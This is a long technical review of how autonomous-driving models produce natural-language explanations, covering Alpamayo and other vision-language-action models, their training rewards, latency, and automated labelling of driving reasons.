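Software can also write explanations from a record of the scene. In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) first recorded a driving instructor who thought aloud as he drove through London. He usually said what he had noticed, then what he planned to do, and then made general remarks. Sometimes he added what would have happened if he had acted differently, for example if he had tried to go around a bus.

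To produce commentary in this style, the team made a record for each video frame. It lists the most influential road user in the car's own lane and in the lanes beside it, the state of the traffic light, and the car's current and next actions. Annotators supplied the labels behind these entries by hand. The team then trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to predict the current action from the rest of the record. The software explains a prediction in four steps:

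1. It selects one of the trees that voted for the predicted action.
2. It collects the conditions on the path through that tree, such as "the traffic light is not green".
3. It keeps the conditions that contributed most to the prediction.
4. It turns them into a sentence using ready-made phrases.

One explanation was "Traffic light is not green on ego's lane, so ego stops", where "ego" is the recording car. The software explains what would have led to a different action by finding a nearby branch of the tree that ends in that action and reversing the condition where the two branches split.

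The forest predicted 75% of the test actions correctly. Twenty people with UK driving licences then rated the explanations for 12 short clips, three for each action. They rated the explanations of stopping and moving higher than those of lane changes. On average, 14 of the 20 called an explanation of a stop correct, but only 2.3 did so for a lane change to the right. Among the alternative explanations, however, they rated those for moving lowest.

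The errors were easy to trace. In one clip, the forest misclassified a lane change to the right as driving straight, so the software explained the wrong action and gave a green light as the reason. In another, the car had to change lanes because its lane ended at some buildings, but the records did not include buildings.

These sentences state conditions that a tree in the forest actually used. But the forest learned to predict what a human driver did, so even a faithful explanation of its prediction may not give the driver's reasons.

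*Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (Kühn, Omeiza and Kunze, 2023) trains a neural text generator on sentences made from scene labels. Its dataset, SAX, comes from 9.5 hours of driving in London with live commentary from the driver. Annotators marked the road users and judged, partly from the commentary, how much each had influenced the driver. Software then turned these labels into standard sentences such as "Car is stopping because pedestrian is crossing on ego's lane". The dataset has 491 sequences of about three seconds each, roughly 25 minutes in total, and its sentences use only 34 different words.

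Kühn and colleagues trained their own version of Kim and colleagues' strongly aligned model on each dataset. On BLEU, another word-overlap score with a maximum of 100, the justifications scored 41.1 on SAX and 0.3 on BDD-X. But the team read a selection of the SAX justifications and found that none was perfect and the meaning was often wrong. In one, the model wrote that the car was moving when it was stopping, but the rest of the sentence matched the reference exactly. Because the SAX justifications use so few words and only one sentence pattern, even a wrong explanation shares most of its words with the right one.

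### Attaching text to newer driving models

By 2024, some driving models produced intermediate results that a text generator could use directly, such as detected objects, their predicted motion and the planned path. Ding and colleagues froze one of these models and trained a connecting network to pass its results to a language model. They also trained on questions about the driving model's own results, such as how many cars it has detected or where it plans to go. Software generates these questions and takes the answers from the driving model during training, so nobody has to label them. If the driving model has missed a pedestrian, the correct answer leaves that pedestrian out, which is useful for a passenger who wants to know whether the car has detected anyone. People still had to write the reasons for the car's actions, which they did for 34,000 keyframes in the Nu-X explanations.

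*LMAD* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar design to newer VLMs. Its system also turns the planned path into a short phrase, such as "Go straight, acceleration", and gives it to the VLM along with the driving model's features. On DriveLM, a set of about 378,000 questions and answers about driving scenes, the full system raised the overall scores of three VLMs by 1.6 to 1.7 points. *GridDriver* (2026) predicts trajectories and explanations together, and ran on a research vehicle without controlling it. According to the paper, visual grounding and consistent reasoning remain problems.

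*DRIFT* (Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model with 135 million parameters to write commentary from the driving model's features. The language model is small enough for an embedded computer, and engineers can switch it off. The planner can use either the language model's internal representation of the commentary or a substitute that a small module computes without the language model. One planning step takes 35 milliseconds without the language model and 172 with it.

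The team also trained a version whose planner receives nothing from the commentary. In simulated driving, the commentary still matched the planned speed 87.2% of the time, compared with 93.2% in the linked version and 65.6% for the best constant answer. For steering, the figures were almost equal, at 85.0% and 85.2%. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues had expected high agreement even without a link, because the commentary and the planner's training data come from the same expert driver. Text that matches the car's path is therefore weak evidence that one influenced the other.

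### In the annotators' words, one manoeuvre at a time

These systems differ in the human labels they need, but each explanation covers only a short stretch of driving:

| System | Human labels behind the explanations | What one explanation covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Jin and colleagues | BDD-X sentences with start and end times | One action, typically about 10 seconds |
| Ben-Younes and colleagues | HDD cause labels or BDD-X sentences | The current moment (HDD) or one action (BDD-X) |
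| Xu and colleagues | Possible actions, listed reasons and marked objects | One image |
| Omeiza and colleagues | Road users, their actions and their influence on the driver | One frame |
| Kühn and colleagues | Similar labels, plus the driver's live commentary | About 3 seconds |
| Ding and colleagues | Nu-X explanations | One keyframe |
| Aghajanzadeh and colleagues | None for the commentary, which software and a VLM supply | The current moment |

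A generator trained on human-written reasons learns to write what an annotator would write. If the driving model brakes at a crossing in response only to the brake lights ahead, the generator's training target could still be "because a pedestrian is about to cross." Access to the driving model's features gives the generator better information, but training never rewards it for naming the feature that caused the braking.

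On BDD-X, the annotators' start and end times also determine where each explanation begins and ends. For live use, Jin and colleagues instead gave ADAPT the last several seconds of video. None of the generators in the table receives its earlier explanations as input. If the car brakes for a pedestrian, waits and then moves off, such a system can produce a sensible sentence for each action, but it has no record linking all three to the same pedestrian.

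## Making the driving model state its reason before it acts

Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) write why the car should brake before they plan the braking, rather than relying on a text generator attached to a finished driving model. The text is one of the inputs to the plan, so it can affect the decision, but writing it delays the car's response.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are a practical example of this approach. The company presented the first one as Alpamayo-R1 in November 2025 and renamed it Alpamayo 1 two months later, according to its fact sheet on the models, *LLM Info* (2026).

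### Images, motion, reason, path

*Alpamayo-R1* treats the camera images, recent motion, reason and trajectory as one sequence of tokens, the small units a language model reads and writes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. Most of the paper's experiments use two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto. A VLM called Cosmos-Reason reads the images and motion, then writes the reason one token at a time.

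The reason is usually a sentence or two, such as "Ego is nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers". Each of NVIDIA's training examples, most of which were labelled automatically, includes at most one decision about speed and one about steering, chosen from a fixed list of 15. The rest of the text describes what in the scene led to the decision.

The list distinguishes some decisions that look the same from outside. At the crossing, the model would have to choose between following the car ahead and yielding to the pedestrian, although both mean braking. The labelling rules give priority to the immediate cause, so the expected answer would probably be following the car ahead, and the text might not mention the pedestrian.

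### A separate decoder for the trajectory

During training, the VLM in Alpamayo-R1 also writes trajectories as tokens. Each trajectory consists of 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures, which measure how sharply the path bends. Rounding each value to one of a set of fixed levels gives 128 tokens.

When the model drives, a smaller network called the action expert produces the trajectory instead. It starts with random accelerations and curvatures, *a*, and corrects them step by step:

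*a*(t+δ) = *a*(t) + δ · *v*(*a*(t), images, motion, reason).

Here *v* is the direction of the correction, which the network has learned to compute, and t runs from 0 to 1. This technique, called flow matching, turns random values into a finished plan in ten steps at the default step size δ of 0.1. Equations of motion then convert the plan into positions.

NVIDIA compared the action expert with a version that wrote the trajectory as tokens. The action expert kept acceleration within a comfortable range in 97.4% of its trajectories, against 44.1% for the other version. Its minimum ADE, the error of the best of six proposed trajectories, was also slightly lower, at 0.644 metres against 0.681.

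The action expert uses the internal values that the VLM computed for the images, the motion and the reason, rather than the text of the finished sentence. Because it has the values for the images, it could in principle plan a path from those without using the reason.

Errors in the action expert's path also do not change the VLM during training, which keeps the two networks partly separate. 雷峰网's *英伟达博客发声*, a Chinese trade-press article from November 2026, points out that the same arrangement has a drawback in a later Alpamayo model, because the action expert's training cannot correct the VLM when it misreads the scene.

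### Three stages of training

In the first stage, the VLM learns to drive from recordings of people driving, without writing reasons. In the second, it trains on 700,000 video segments, each paired with a reason, and learns to give a high probability to the reason and the recorded trajectory together.

After these two stages, the model still made errors that more imitation would not necessarily fix. It sometimes cited things that were not in the scene. In one example, it wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but it planned a path on which the car stopped halfway and stayed there.

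The third stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts. The model produces several pairs of reason and trajectory for the same scene. Each pair gets a total reward *r*, and training compares it with the average of the group:

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*.

Pairs with a positive *A* become more likely relative to the others. An extra term in the training objective penalises the model for differing too much from the version produced by the second stage.

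The reward has three parts:

- **Reasoning quality.** A large reasoning model, the critic, looks at the scene and compares the generated reason with a reference. It gives a score from 0 to 5 for describing the right behaviour and the right causes.
- **Consistency.** Software converts the planned trajectory into simple manoeuvres, such as gentle deceleration, and compares them with the behaviour that the reason describes. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match. Otherwise it is 0, including when the software can't work out what the reason says the car will do.
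- **Trajectory quality.** This part penalises distance from the human driver's path, collisions and abrupt changes in acceleration.

NVIDIA added the rewards one at a time to a version with 0.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The ADE in this table is for the model's most likely attempt out of six, so it is higher than the minimum ADE.

| Training | ADE (m) | Reasoning quality (0–5) | Consistency (0–1) | Close encounters with other road users |
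|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two stages only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reward for reasoning | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With rewards for reasoning and consistency | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With a safety reward as well | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

In the second row, rewarding only good reasons improved the reasons but made the planned path match them less well, so judging a model by its text alone can mislead. Adding the consistency reward corrected the mismatch and also brought the path closer to the human driver's.

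However, the consistency reward only checks what the car does. If the model writes that it is yielding to a pedestrian but brakes because of the brake lights ahead, it still gets the full reward. Testing whether the reasoning trace controls the trajectory requires changing the text or the scene.

The gain in reasoning quality, from 3.1 to 4.5, should also be read with caution because the same kind of critic supplied both the reward and the final grade. NVIDIA later tested the effect of different rewards on a newer Alpamayo model. 雷峰网 reports that training with a baseline reward raised the ratings that a model gave the reasons by 13.4%, but raised people's ratings by only 1.8%. With AlpaJudge, which NVIDIA had calibrated against human ratings, the model's ratings rose by 10.2% and people's by 11.4%.

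### Other routes from text to trajectory

Other VLAs connect the words and the path in different ways, and this limits what their explanations can be.

AutoVLA (2025) writes its text first, then generates tokens that stand for short movements of the car. The same network produces both, and the movements can depend on every word before them, so the text can help determine the path, as in the Alpamayo models. An engineer can test whether it does by changing the text and checking whether the path changes.

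ORION's language model passes a separate planner a planning token instead of text. The token is a list of numbers that summarises the model's reasoning. ORION can describe the considerations behind the token in a sentence, but nobody can check that sentence by reading the token.

In OmniDrive, the planner does not depend on the explanation, which comes from a model that processes the same scene. The explanation may be accurate, but the car would have taken the same path without it. The same is true of the text generators that researchers attached to earlier driving models.

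Two newer designs mainly address speed. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) gives the VLM a set of learned queries, one for each part of the planned movement, and reads out the whole movement in a single step. *AutoMoT* (2026) lets the reasoning and planning parts share information in every layer but run at different rates, so the car can update its plan without waiting for new text. A drawback is that the text may be older than the path. At 10 metres per second, a reason written half a second ago describes the street as it looked from five metres back.

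### Whether writing reasons improves driving

The best evidence that stating reasons helps is a comparison in *Alpamayo-R1*. NVIDIA further trained the same base model on the same videos in three ways. One version learned to predict only the trajectory, another learned to name simple manoeuvres before the trajectory, and the third learned to write full reasons first. The table gives the minimum ADE in metres over six seconds.

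| Test | Trajectory only | Manoeuvres, then trajectory | Reason, then trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes, 0.5 billion parameters, no route given | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary scenes, 3 billion parameters, no route given | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| Ordinary scenes, 0.5 billion parameters, route given | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Difficult scenes, 0.5 billion parameters, route given | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

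Stating full reasons gave the lowest error every time, and helped most in difficult scenes, where it cut the error by about 13 centimetres. Naming only the manoeuvre produced roughly half of that gain, and more than two thirds of the gain in the larger model. Some of the benefit may therefore come from committing to an action in words rather than from stating its cause.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of learning from reasons from the effect of writing them during the test, because the third version did both. The network of Xu and colleagues chose actions better after learning to predict reasons, but it may not have used the predicted reasons to choose. If learning from reasons is enough, a car could drive just as well without writing any.

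NVIDIA then tested the models in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded streets and shows the model what it would see as it moves. The models drove through 75 difficult 20-second scenes in which other road users repeated their recorded movements. The model that gave reasons left the road in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% for the model that didn't. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of less than one scene and well within the reported uncertainty.

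The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres. When NVIDIA counted only the close encounters for which the car was responsible, the two versions scored almost the same, at 0.86 without reasons and 0.87 with them. In simulation, the clearest improvement was in staying on the road, and the evidence for fewer dangerous encounters is weak. In its fact sheet, NVIDIA describes the 35% reduction as a drop in close encounters, but in the paper that figure is for leaving the road.

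KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a driving model that works without text and is much smaller than Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, yet scored higher than both in the same simulator, AlpaSim. The model has 68 million parameters and was trained in less than a day on a single computer with eight graphics processors. It uses only the front camera, the car's speed and, optionally, points along the route. It learned from about 1,800 hours of public recordings, compared with 80,000 hours for Alpamayo 1.

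KE:SAI attributes much of the difficulty in training such models to shortcuts. For example, a model may learn to keep its current speed because that is usually right in the recordings, and then brake too late when the car ahead slows. The training recipe therefore withholds the speed and route points until the network has learned to interpret the images. This is another way to make a driving model respond to the street, and it requires no explanations.

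The result shows that a model can drive well by this measure without producing any text, so the case for written reasons depends more on what people can do with them. It doesn't show that reasons are useless, because the models differ in almost everything else. About seven hours of the small model's training data also came from AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have helped it in that simulator.

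### Larger models, better text

NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1.5 in March 2026. It has about 10 billion parameters, like the published version of Alpamayo 1, and can also follow navigation instructions and answer a user's questions about the scene. However, it generates new text for each answer, which may not describe what affected the driving.

Alpamayo 2 Super followed in August and has 34 billion parameters. It accepts images from up to seven cameras, so its reasons can mention a car approaching from behind, which the original two-camera setup could not capture. When it answers a question, it can draw a box around the object it is referring to, so a reviewer can check whether the object is there. NVIDIA lists about 3.7 million reasons in the model's training data, compared with 3 million for the two earlier models.

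| | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum ADE over 6.4 seconds, difficult scenes | 1.22 m | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
| AlpaSim score | 0.73 | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| Reasoning score | not given | 0.414 | 0.433 |

Tripling the size of the model barely changed its trajectories and improved its reasons only slightly. NVIDIA reports a score of 0.502 on the same reasoning test for GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, so by this measure GPT-5.5 can write better reasons about driving than a model built to drive. Describing a scene well and controlling a car well are to some extent different skills, and Hu and colleagues list connecting the two as an open problem for VLAs in general.

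The driving scores depend a lot on the details of the test. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the documentation published with the model, reports an AlpaSim score of 0.81 for Alpamayo 1.5 on 910 scenes. The later comparison reports 1.37 on 913 scenes.

### The time it takes to write

*Alpamayo-R1* gives 100 milliseconds as the usual limit for each update of a car's driving plan. On a powerful workstation graphics card, the model needed 99 milliseconds. Processing the images and other inputs took 20 milliseconds, writing a reason of 40 tokens took 70, and computing the trajectory took 9. Without the reason, an update took 29 milliseconds.

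At that speed, each extra token takes 1.75 milliseconds. An explanation of 200 tokens, about a paragraph, would take 350 milliseconds, during which a car at 10 metres per second travels 3.5 metres. If the trajectory has to wait for the text, this is a strong reason to keep the text short. Forty tokens are enough to state one decision and its immediate cause, but leave little room to explain how the decision follows from the previous one.

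NVIDIA drove a test car with Alpamayo-R1 through city traffic without human intervention. Computers in production cars have tighter limits, and the larger Alpamayo models are too big for them, so in November 2026 the company released Alpamayo 2 Edge, which has about 2 billion parameters in the part that reads images and writes text. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports a time of 160 to 190 milliseconds from camera image to trajectory on the company's in-car computer.

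Alpamayo 2 Edge saves time by skipping the reason in routine driving. According to 雷峰网, it writes a single marker instead and then produces the trajectory. The model has learned from examples when to do this, and NVIDIA has not described any separate system that checks whether the situation is routine. The action expert plans a path from the images whether or not the model writes a reason.

Any account of a long drive has to leave things out, but the model learned to leave out text to save computing time, so it may skip moments that a passenger or an investigator would ask about. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, when an explanation would matter most, it may also treat the scene as routine and write nothing.

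The models also have little information about the past when they write a reason. Alpamayo 1.5 receives images from the last 0.4 seconds, and Alpamayo 2 Edge from the last two seconds at most. Like the older text generators, neither receives its own earlier reasons as a standard input. If the car stopped ten seconds ago, the model can explain why the car is still waiting only if the cause is still visible or has just disappeared.

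### Reasons in the laboratory and on the road

In August 2026, before the release of Alpamayo 2 Edge, NVIDIA described all its published Alpamayo models as data-centre tools. It expected the first production cars with smaller versions to arrive around the end of 2026 or early 2027. According to the fact sheet, the models have been downloaded more than 600,000 times, but this should not be treated as evidence that carmakers have put them on the road.

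For now, the text is mainly useful to developers, who can use it to search recordings for unusual situations, grade smaller models and look for the source of a failure. If the car hits a cone that wasn't in its stated reason, for example, the fault may lie in perception, but if the reason included the cone and the path still went through it, planning is a better place to start. NVIDIA also feeds the reasons into Halos, its system for safety checks.

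Developers can leave the explanations out of a production car by training a small model to copy the large model's trajectories or internal values, a process called distillation. The car would still benefit from the large model's training in explanation, but its passengers would get no explanations unless the developer kept that ability too.

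## Producing explanation labels automatically

A large VLM wrote the reasons for most of the 700,000 video segments in Alpamayo-R1's second training stage. It used recordings of human driving and described what the car did and why. Writing all the reasons by hand would have taken about 58,000 hours, even at five minutes per segment. Like the BDD-X crowdworkers, the VLM was explaining someone else's driving. It is much faster than they were, but it sometimes cites things that aren't in the scene, such as a road sign.

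### From a recording to one sentence

*Alpamayo-R1* lists several faults in earlier datasets. Some labels advise caution without naming an action. Others give reasons that don't explain the decision, such as sunny weather or a wide road, and some cite events that happened after it. NVIDIA's labelling method, called Chain of Causation, is meant to prevent these faults by giving the VLM a series of narrow tasks instead of asking it directly for an explanation.

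Suppose a 20-second recording shows a person driving towards the crossing at 10 metres per second. The car ahead brakes at 6.0 seconds, while a pedestrian is walking towards the kerb. The driver starts to brake at 7.0 seconds and stops at 12.0 seconds. The pedestrian steps onto the road at 9.0 seconds. The method would label this recording in five steps:

1. **Select the clip.** Software searches the recordings for 16 kinds of scenario. In 11 of them the car has to react at once, for example to a red light. In the other five it prepares for something, such as a lane change that traffic is blocking. This clip matches "slow for the lead vehicle". Clips without a clear decision drop out.
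2. **Find the keyframe.** A program classifies the car's motion ten times a second, using seven categories for speed and seven for steering. At 7.0 seconds the speed category changes from "maintain speed" to "gentle decelerate". NVIDIA's definition for this scenario puts the keyframe half a second before the braking, at 6.5 seconds.
3. **List the causes.** The VLM looks for possible causes in the two seconds before the keyframe, from 4.5 to 6.5 seconds. It finds the braking car, the pedestrian on the pavement and the crossing.
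4. **Identify the decision.** The VLM now uses the video and the car's recorded path from 6.5 to 12.5 seconds. The car slows and stops behind the car ahead, so the decision is "lead obstacle following". The car stays in its lane, so there is no steering decision.
5. **Compose the sentence.** The VLM ranks the causes, keeps those that directly affected the decision, and writes something like "Slow down to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, which is braking".

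Given the scene at 6.5 seconds, the driver could have braked or changed lanes. The fourth step needs the later video to determine which one happened.

The pedestrian drops out in the last step, whereas a hand-made *CASCADE* graph could keep them as the cause behind the cause.

### How the future gets into a label

If the VLM saw the whole clip and could write without constraints, it might well write "The car slows down because a pedestrian is crossing the road". That would be future leakage, since nobody was on the road at 6.5 seconds.

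The error harms the driving model trained on the label. The model receives images only up to the keyframe, which show a pedestrian on the pavement, but the label trains it to write that someone is crossing. With enough examples like this, the model learns to state things that its input images don't show. Reviewers who watch the whole clip can easily miss the error, because they see the pedestrian cross.

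NVIDIA's human annotators use a tool that separates the first two seconds from the next six. *Alpamayo-R1* describes prompting the VLM to make the same separation, which is a weaker safeguard than withholding the later frames.

The two-second window also rules out explanations that depend on earlier events. If the driver slows because of a roadworks sign the car passed ten seconds earlier, the label can't include the sign. The labelling model receives video at two frames a second so that the eight seconds fit within its input limit. At that rate, half an hour of driving would be 3,600 frames for each camera.

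Finding keyframes from changes in motion can also miss decisions. If a driver considers braking and decides against it, the recorded speed may not show it. NVIDIA's scenario list includes one such case, in which the car keeps going past a pedestrian who is waiting to cross.

### What people still do

According to NVIDIA, people need to label or verify about 10% of the data. The company considers this portion essential for further training and for testing both the automatic labels and the driving model.

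The human annotators follow the same order as the VLM. They mark possible causes in the first two seconds of a recording, then watch the next six. They discard recordings of illegal or unsafe driving, choose the decision and write the reason. A second annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors re-examine 10% to 20% of them. The checkers ask whether each decision has a cause, whether the cause explains the decision, and whether the label names the immediate cause rather than a background condition. For a car waiting third in a queue, the immediate cause is the stopped car in front, and the red light is a background condition. If the driver made no new decision, the label should be "none".

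NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) announced manually verified labels for part of the company's public driving dataset. NVIDIA later released the labelling software as open source. An announcement in the trade magazine Pipeline describes the software as working "with no human annotation required". Nobody has to annotate a new clip, but people chose the scenarios and the list of decisions, and checked samples of the output to see whether the method worked.

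### Checking the labels

To measure label quality, NVIDIA used GPT-5 to judge an evaluation set of 2,000 samples. Asking a language model for an overall grade makes it more likely to invent justifications, so the team instead asked true-or-false questions about whether the label has the right decision, whether the causes it names were present, and whether those causes explain the decision. People evaluated the same labels, and GPT-5 agreed with their judgments 92% of the time.

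By this measure, the Chain of Causation labels scored 132.8% higher for cause and effect than free-form reasons, or about 2.3 times as high. *Alpamayo-R1* does not give the two scores, but if the maximum is 100, the free-form reasons can't have scored above 43. Part of the difference may come from the format, because only the Chain of Causation labels had to name a decision and its main causes.

The 92% agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers people accepted. If they accepted 85%, for example, a judge that accepted everything would agree with them 85% of the time.

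GPT-5 is the judge, but NVIDIA also names it as an example of the models that write the labels. If it mistakes a parked car for a braking one when it writes a label, it may make the same mistake when it checks the label. The comparison with people would reveal this only if the team examined the disagreements separately instead of relying on a single agreement rate.

Another option is to have a different model judge the explanations. In *DriveAgent-R1*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter VLM write reasons for 4,000 training examples. A separate model scored the reasons for coherence, and the software regenerated any below a threshold. This avoids having a model score its own output, but a coherent reason can still be wrong about what is happening on the street.

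### Showing the labeller the true path

Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) took a simpler approach in *Poutine*, in which no human wrote or checked the labels. They gave a 72-billion-parameter VLM three camera frames from the last second, the route instruction, the car's path over the past four seconds and its true path over the next five. The VLM answered yes-or-no questions about which kinds of object mattered, explained the path in a short text, and picked a speed and a manoeuvre from fixed lists.

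Twelve graphics processors produced 240,500 labels for about 94 hours of recorded driving in 24 hours. At the pace of the Nu-X annotators, who wrote timed sentences by hand, people would have needed about 2,100 hours to label the same recordings.

Rowe and colleagues deliberately included the future path and found that it made the text match the recorded driving much better. They state that the labels explain a given path rather than predict one, so the labeller's task is to justify driving that has already happened.

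The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter driving model on these labels and tested it using a score from Waymo's driving challenge. The score ranges from 4 to 10 and depends on how close a planned path comes to paths rated by human experts. The model scored 8.12 when trained with the labels and 7.94 without them. The recorded human driving scored 8.13.

NVIDIA's comparison left open whether a model benefits from learning from reasons or from writing them while it drives. In these results, the benefit came from training. The model that learned from the reasons scored 8.12 without writing any during the test and 8.08 when it wrote them first. All the differences are small, and Rowe and colleagues report no margin of error for them.

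### Composing the reason from text alone

Driving through roadworks is hard to label automatically. A VLM can recognise cones and barriers, but when it has to explain the driving, it tends to cite more familiar things, such as traffic lights. *WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Chain of Causation method to this problem.

Before the VLM does anything, specialised vision models detect the objects in each frame, estimate how far away they are and track them from frame to frame. The detector looks for 45 categories specific to roadworks and 11 general ones. Software turns the results into a list, which goes into every later step:

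1. The VLM chooses a decision about speed and one about steering. It sees six frames, three of them from after the keyframe, with the car's past and future path drawn on them.
2. It picks the causes. For this it sees only the keyframe and the two frames before it, about 0.8 seconds in all.
3. It combines the decision and the causes into a sentence with the word "because" in the middle. It receives no images in this step, so it can't bring in anything new from the video.
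4. GPT-5.2 reviews the result against frames from the whole clip and gives it a score from 0 to 10. Labels that score below 8 are left out of the training data.

This design withholds the later frames while the VLM chooses the causes, rather than instructing it to ignore them. But the VLM still receives information that depends on the future. It has already been given the decision, and its object list separates objects in the car's path from those at the side. The software defines that path as a corridor around the route the car later took.

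The team trained an 8-billion-parameter VLM on 14,331 keyframes and tested it on 2,032 others. The dataset records paths as positions in the image, so the errors are in pixels instead of metres.

| Training | ADE (pixels) | Planned paths that hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 12.10 | 14.66% |
| Reason, then path | 11.87 | 12.34% |
| Reason and named manoeuvre, then path | 11.01 | 11.49% |
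| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 10.68 | 7.03% |

Jiang and colleagues report that their reasoning labels reduced the error by 9.0%, a figure that includes the effect of naming the manoeuvre, such as "steer left". The reasons alone reduced the error by 1.9%. The reasons improved safety more, lowering the share of paths that hit an obstacle by more than two percentage points. The last training stage, which rewards the model when its path matches its named manoeuvre, reduced the error by another 3.0%.

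The review step has the same weakness as NVIDIA's, because GPT-5.2 wrote the best-performing labels and also judged them. One person with driving-research experience scored 100 labels as a check. GPT-5.2 made the same pass-or-fail decision as this person on 92% of them. A smaller VLM, which the team also used as a labeller, matched the person on only 81% and scored labels too high, averaging 9.17 against the person's 8.41.

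### Guesses made after the event

All these methods have a VLM infer a human driver's reasons from a recording, so they have the same limits as human onlookers. Because the VLM's input includes what the driver did, it may also attribute the action to something visible even when the real reason wasn't visible.

*Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of that knowledge by having the same large VLM explain 100 difficult scenes twice. The scenes involved hard braking, stops and sharp turns. For each scene, both prompts contained the same 12 images, information about the car's motion and instructions to reason from the scene. The only difference was that one prompt also contained ten points along the path the car went on to take.

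Two people then scored the explanations without knowing which version they were reading. They counted fabrications that could affect the decision, such as a nonexistent object or traffic signal, as severe.

| | Future path hidden | Future path shown |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with a severe invention | 29.0% | 50.0% |
| Preferred in a direct comparison | 60.5% | 24.0% |

The remaining 15.5% of comparisons were ties. In one example, the VLM's input showed that the car was going to turn, and its explanation attributed the turn to a mandatory-turn sign that did not exist.

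This is good evidence that knowing the outcome makes explanations worse, because nothing else in the prompt changed. The evidence applies most directly to the labels of Rowe and colleagues, whose VLM also sees the path before explaining. It is harder to apply to NVIDIA's method, because the labeller is supposed to list the causes before it uses the path. The scenes were chosen to be difficult, so the rates for ordinary driving are probably lower.

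Even with the path hidden, 29% of the explanations contained a severe invention. Hiding the path also brings back the problem Rowe and colleagues wanted to avoid. A VLM that isn't given the path may give a sensible reason for braking when the driver changed lanes. The raters in the experiment did not see the true path either, so their scores don't measure how often this happened.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues therefore use the recorded path as a check instead of a hint. A model first looks at the scene and commits to a decision in words. Only then does it see several possible paths, one of which closely matches the recording, and it has to pick the one that fits its decision. Its reward is

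*R* = *R*(choice) · *R*(reasons),

where *R*(choice) is 1 for the right path and 0 otherwise, and *R*(reasons) is the weighted share of points on a checklist that the written reasoning covers. A correct guess with poor reasoning earns little, and good reasoning that leads to the wrong path earns nothing. On 500 difficult scenes, training with this reward raised the share of correct choices from 56.6% to 77.9% for a model with 8 billion parameters.

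The model learns from its own attempts, so it doesn't need written explanations to copy. Another VLM writes the checklist for each scene without seeing the recorded path. If that VLM leaves a pedestrian off the checklist, the reward won't encourage the model to mention that pedestrian.

None of these experiments compares a machine-written reason with what the driver would have said, although the *NARRATE* recordings would make this possible.

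### Errors that pass from teacher to student

A model trained on another model's labels can also learn the other model's mistakes. *Alpamayo-R1* warns that automatic labels may contain imperfect causes and that the driving model may pick up the labels' quirks instead of learning to reason about causes.

*WorkDrive* gives a rough measure of how much the teacher's quality matters. A model trained without reasons had an error of 12.10 pixels. Training on reasons that a weaker VLM wrote without the object list did not improve this (12.11 pixels), while training on reasons that GPT-5.2 wrote under the same conditions reduced the error to 11.91 pixels.

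Dividing the work between models can add errors. *Reason or Recite* (2026) examines 44,040 machine-written annotations for videos of unusual traffic events. One model described each video, and a second turned the descriptions into questions, answers and step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning cites sources that a model trained on it would never receive, and some of the annotations contradict the video. *WorkDrive* runs a similar risk, since the step that writes the sentence has no images to check earlier steps against, and only the final review can catch their errors.

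VLMs may also be poor at distinguishing the objects that cause a driving decision from those that are merely present. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), researchers masked objects in driving scenes and asked people and VLMs whether the decision should change. People changed their decisions only when the masked object was a cause, while the VLMs changed theirs about as often for irrelevant objects as for causes. The VLMs were choosing actions, not labelling recordings, but a labeller with the same weakness could name the right cause through a learned association and could just as easily name a wrong one.

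NVIDIA now also offers its driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, as a labeller, and expects it to shorten labelling from months to days. By default, the model receives the car's recorded future path. Without that recording, it can predict a path and explain it as though the car had driven it. This label describes what the model would do, so it avoids guessing at a driver's motives, but there is no human driving to check it against.

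On 8,000 clips, labels from Alpamayo 2 Super had a similarity of 0.652 to labels by experts, compared with 0.450 for a general-purpose VLM of similar size. An internal NVIDIA model scored the similarity. NVIDIA gives the same two figures for a different test, on answering questions about scenes, so one pair may be a mistake. If developers train a smaller model on Alpamayo's labels, it could also learn any errors that Alpamayo picked up from the labels it was trained on.

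### Correcting errors at the source

Rules make mistakes too, but they repeat the same mistake, so it is easier to correct by changing the rule. When a VLM invents a sign in one clip, there is no such rule to change. In *Commit2Drive* (2026), rules generate all the labels from the driving record, and a VLM that is not given their source reviews them. In one case, the VLM flagged a label that allowed the car to keep its speed towards a red light. The team changed the rule to forbid this when the stop line is within reach, then regenerated the labels, which applied the correction to every frame.

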